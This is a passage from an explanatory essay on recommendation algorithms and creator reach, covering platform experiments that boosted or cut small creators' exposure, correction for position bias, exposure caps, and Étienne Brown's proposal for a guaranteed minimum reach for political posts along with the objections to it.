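Small creators' videos held people's attention less well. Viewers watched at least 90% of the video in 15.7% of views, compared with 36.0% for other creators' videos.

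The gain came from less active viewers. The most active 1.8% of viewers, who accounted for half of all views, watched slightly less. Hu and colleagues think active viewers care more about variety, which small creators supply. These viewers also watched videos from slightly fewer categories when the platform removed part of the supply.

The evidence that active viewers watched less is weak. Their watch time fell by only about 0.1%, and the published standard errors imply that this fall could be due to chance, although chance would not easily explain the difference between the two groups' responses.

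The 0.33% doesn't measure what small creators are worth to the platform, because viewers could still see the other half of their videos. The experiment involved less than 1% of the platform's traffic, so most creators would hardly have noticed losing viewers. It is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if small creators lost half their exposure everywhere and some stopped posting.

### Giving small creators more exposure

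The second experiment tested how creators respond to more exposure. For two weeks in March 2022, the platform raised the ranking of videos by 480,000 small creators and made no change for a similar group. The boosted group got 3.7 times as much exposure and uploaded 5.9% more videos. Likes and comments per view did not change detectably, so the extra videos do not seem to have lowered quality.

That is a small response to a large boost. At the same rate, doubling a creator's exposure would raise uploads by about 3%. The experiment was too short to show whether the boost kept creators from quitting months later.

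The boosted creators gained almost four times as many new followers, roughly in proportion to their extra exposure. But at least half of all creators in the experiment gained none, and the average depends heavily on a few who gained many. The creators who already had the most views, about 1% of the sample, gained about 80 times as many additional followers per creator as the rest. Helping small accounts can therefore leave reach very unequal among them.

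Hu and colleagues propose showing more of small creators' videos to active viewers and fewer to everyone else. They have not tested this rule, and whether it would benefit viewers depends partly on the result for active viewers, which is uncertain.

Few measurements of more recent changes have been published. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system on the short-video app Kwai that starts with a new video and searches for viewers who suit it. The system weights likes and comments more than usual and watch time less, because creators can see likes and comments but not how long people watched. Creators who receive more likes and comments are more likely to post again. The researchers report that the system significantly improved creators' experience.

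Hutchinson (2026), in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*, reports that in July 2026 X began showing people's posts more often to followers whom they follow back. This could help people with few followers, though not those with no mutual followers. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said the ranking had lacked data on mutual follows, which made friends appear less often in people's replies. Bier gave no figures for the effect on reach.

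### Correcting for the position effect

A platform can also leave its slots as they are and change how it interprets engagement. A system that compares raw counts will underrate a post it happened to place low, then place it low again.

To break this part of the popularity feedback, the platform can divide each post's engagement by the attention its slot normally gets:

corrected engagement = engagement ÷ (selection rate in that slot ÷ selection rate in the top slot)

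In the Reddit experiment, the selection rate was about 36% in the top slot and 23% in a typical slot in the bottom half, so adjusting for position would count 23 selections in that lower slot as 36.

To estimate reliably how much attention each slot in the feed gets, the platform has to vary the order of posts at random some of the time. Adjusting likes for these differences in attention also magnifies the effect of chance, because a single like in a slot that gets a tenth of the usual attention counts as ten.

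This correction should help all three aims because the ranking follows appeal more closely. But it may not make reach more equal, since a feed that better identifies the slightly more appealing post can give that post even more of the slots. The correction also does nothing for a post that nobody has seen.

### Shorter lifetimes for posts

Popularity feedback takes time to build a large gap. In the earlier example, a slightly more appealing post led by a factor of 117 after 69 hours. Its lead would have been a factor of 38 after 48 hours and about 8 after 24. X's For You feed drops posts after 48 hours, according to Mick.

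Showing posts for only a short time hurts those that stay useful. A video about mending a bicycle chain may be as good in three years as it is today. A short lifetime also favors people who post often and gives good posts less time to recover from a bad start.

### Caps on exposure

A cap limits a post's audience no matter how the post gained it. In the random sample of English-language YouTube videos, a cap of a million views would have affected about 37 of the 33,772 videos but removed about 40% of all views. Dividing those views equally would have given each video about 3,100 more, compared with the 38 views the median video had. But people who could not watch a hit might watch something they liked less, or nothing.

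*Democracy Needs Reach* (2026), by Étienne Brown, a philosopher at the University of Ottawa, considers a cap on how often a platform may recommend a political post. Brown compares the cap to campaign finance rules that limit the influence of powerful people, but does not defend it, because it could also stop a video of police brutality from reaching the public. It could make elected leaders harder to hold to account, and it would hold back arguments that spread because they are good.

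### Guaranteed minimum exposure

Brown's main proposal is a recommendation floor, which would guarantee political speakers a minimum number of impressions. In the paper's example, a verified account gets 500 impressions for each of up to 10 political posts a week, for a weekly maximum of 5,000. The platform would choose viewers by interest and location, so a post calling for bike lanes in Tokyo would go to people there who follow local politics or cycling.

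The philosopher Niko Kolodny holds that democratic citizens need an equal opportunity to influence politics, which takes more than equal votes. Brown builds on this, arguing that reach is one of the resources people need for that opportunity. How much reach someone has depends partly on money, free time and existing followers, which have little to do with whether others would want to listen.

The floor covers only political speech because political influence is competitive. A small audience may be enough for friendship or self-respect, but a citizen whose opponents have a much larger audience is at a disadvantage in an election.

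A platform cannot tell whether a speaker has a small audience for unfair reasons or because the posts failed to interest people. Brown would give all speakers with small audiences the benefit of the doubt. That is most persuasive when few people have seen a speaker's posts, and less so after a year of guaranteed impressions that hardly anyone responded to. Brown would probably reply that speakers should get the opportunity because they have equal standing, just as a democracy does not give less weight to the votes of people who seldom vote.

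A guaranteed minimum of 500 impressions per post would raise the bottom of the distribution without lowering the top. A post with 40 impressions would rise to 500, so a post with 2 million would have 4,000 times as many instead of 50,000 times. The guarantee would not narrow the gap between posts A and B, with 2,000 and 200,000 viewers, because both are already above the minimum.

### Objections to a floor

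The most serious practical problem is viewers' time, because someone has to receive every guaranteed impression. If 1% of users claimed the full 5,000 a week, the average user would receive 50 guaranteed impressions a week, or about seven a day. That would rise to about 70 a day if 10% claimed them, and about 700 if everyone did, enough to fill 20 of X's 35-post feeds. Some of these posts would have appeared anyway, so the guarantee would add fewer impressions than this, but the number added would still grow as more people took part.

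Brown responds that viewers could scroll past posts they did not want, and that this inconvenience matters less than shutting citizens out of public debate. Brown also doubts that current feeds reflect viewers' choices very well, since they infer what people want from signals such as viewing time. Brown's first point is reasonable for seven posts a day but much weaker for 700. Kwai's system reduces the burden on viewers by limiting how many videos it assigns to each of them, but a platform with such a limit could not guarantee every post its minimum if too many people claimed that guarantee.

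To limit spam, Brown's plan allows each person one verified account and excludes bots and posts that break the platform's rules. It also caps guaranteed exposure each week, so posting more would not raise the guarantee. This would stop one person from flooding the feed, but 1,000 supporters posting from the same script could still claim 5 million impressions a week. Verifying accounts would not resolve whether that is manipulation or ordinary political organizing.

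The platform would also have to decide what counts as political. Brown suggests using platforms' existing categories, along with labels from authors and other users. But a guarantee that applies only to political posts gives people a reason to add a line about an election to a recipe video.

Some critics object that platform owners may exclude or demote whomever they like because the platform belongs to them. Brown answers that ownership matters less when a private space serves a public function, which is why a café may not turn customers away because of their race. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) agrees that low reach can frustrate speakers, but cautions that not all users are owed a large audience and that such a duty might unduly restrict platforms' right to expression. The café comparison does not fully answer that concern, because serving a customer is different from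 recommending what the customer says.

A floor would probably also cost platforms money. In the model in *Dynamic Traffic Allocation for Revenue Maximization on Creator Economy Platform* (2026), a platform earns the most when it gives the most capable creator as much traffic as they can use and gives other creators traffic only if their ability is above a certain level. A company that followed this rule would not choose a universal floor, so a floor might require regulation. Brown accepts that possibility and compares the cost to that of health labels on cigarettes.

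Brown does not specify how large the floor should be. Setting it would require impression data that platforms keep private, as well as simulations of how people would respond.
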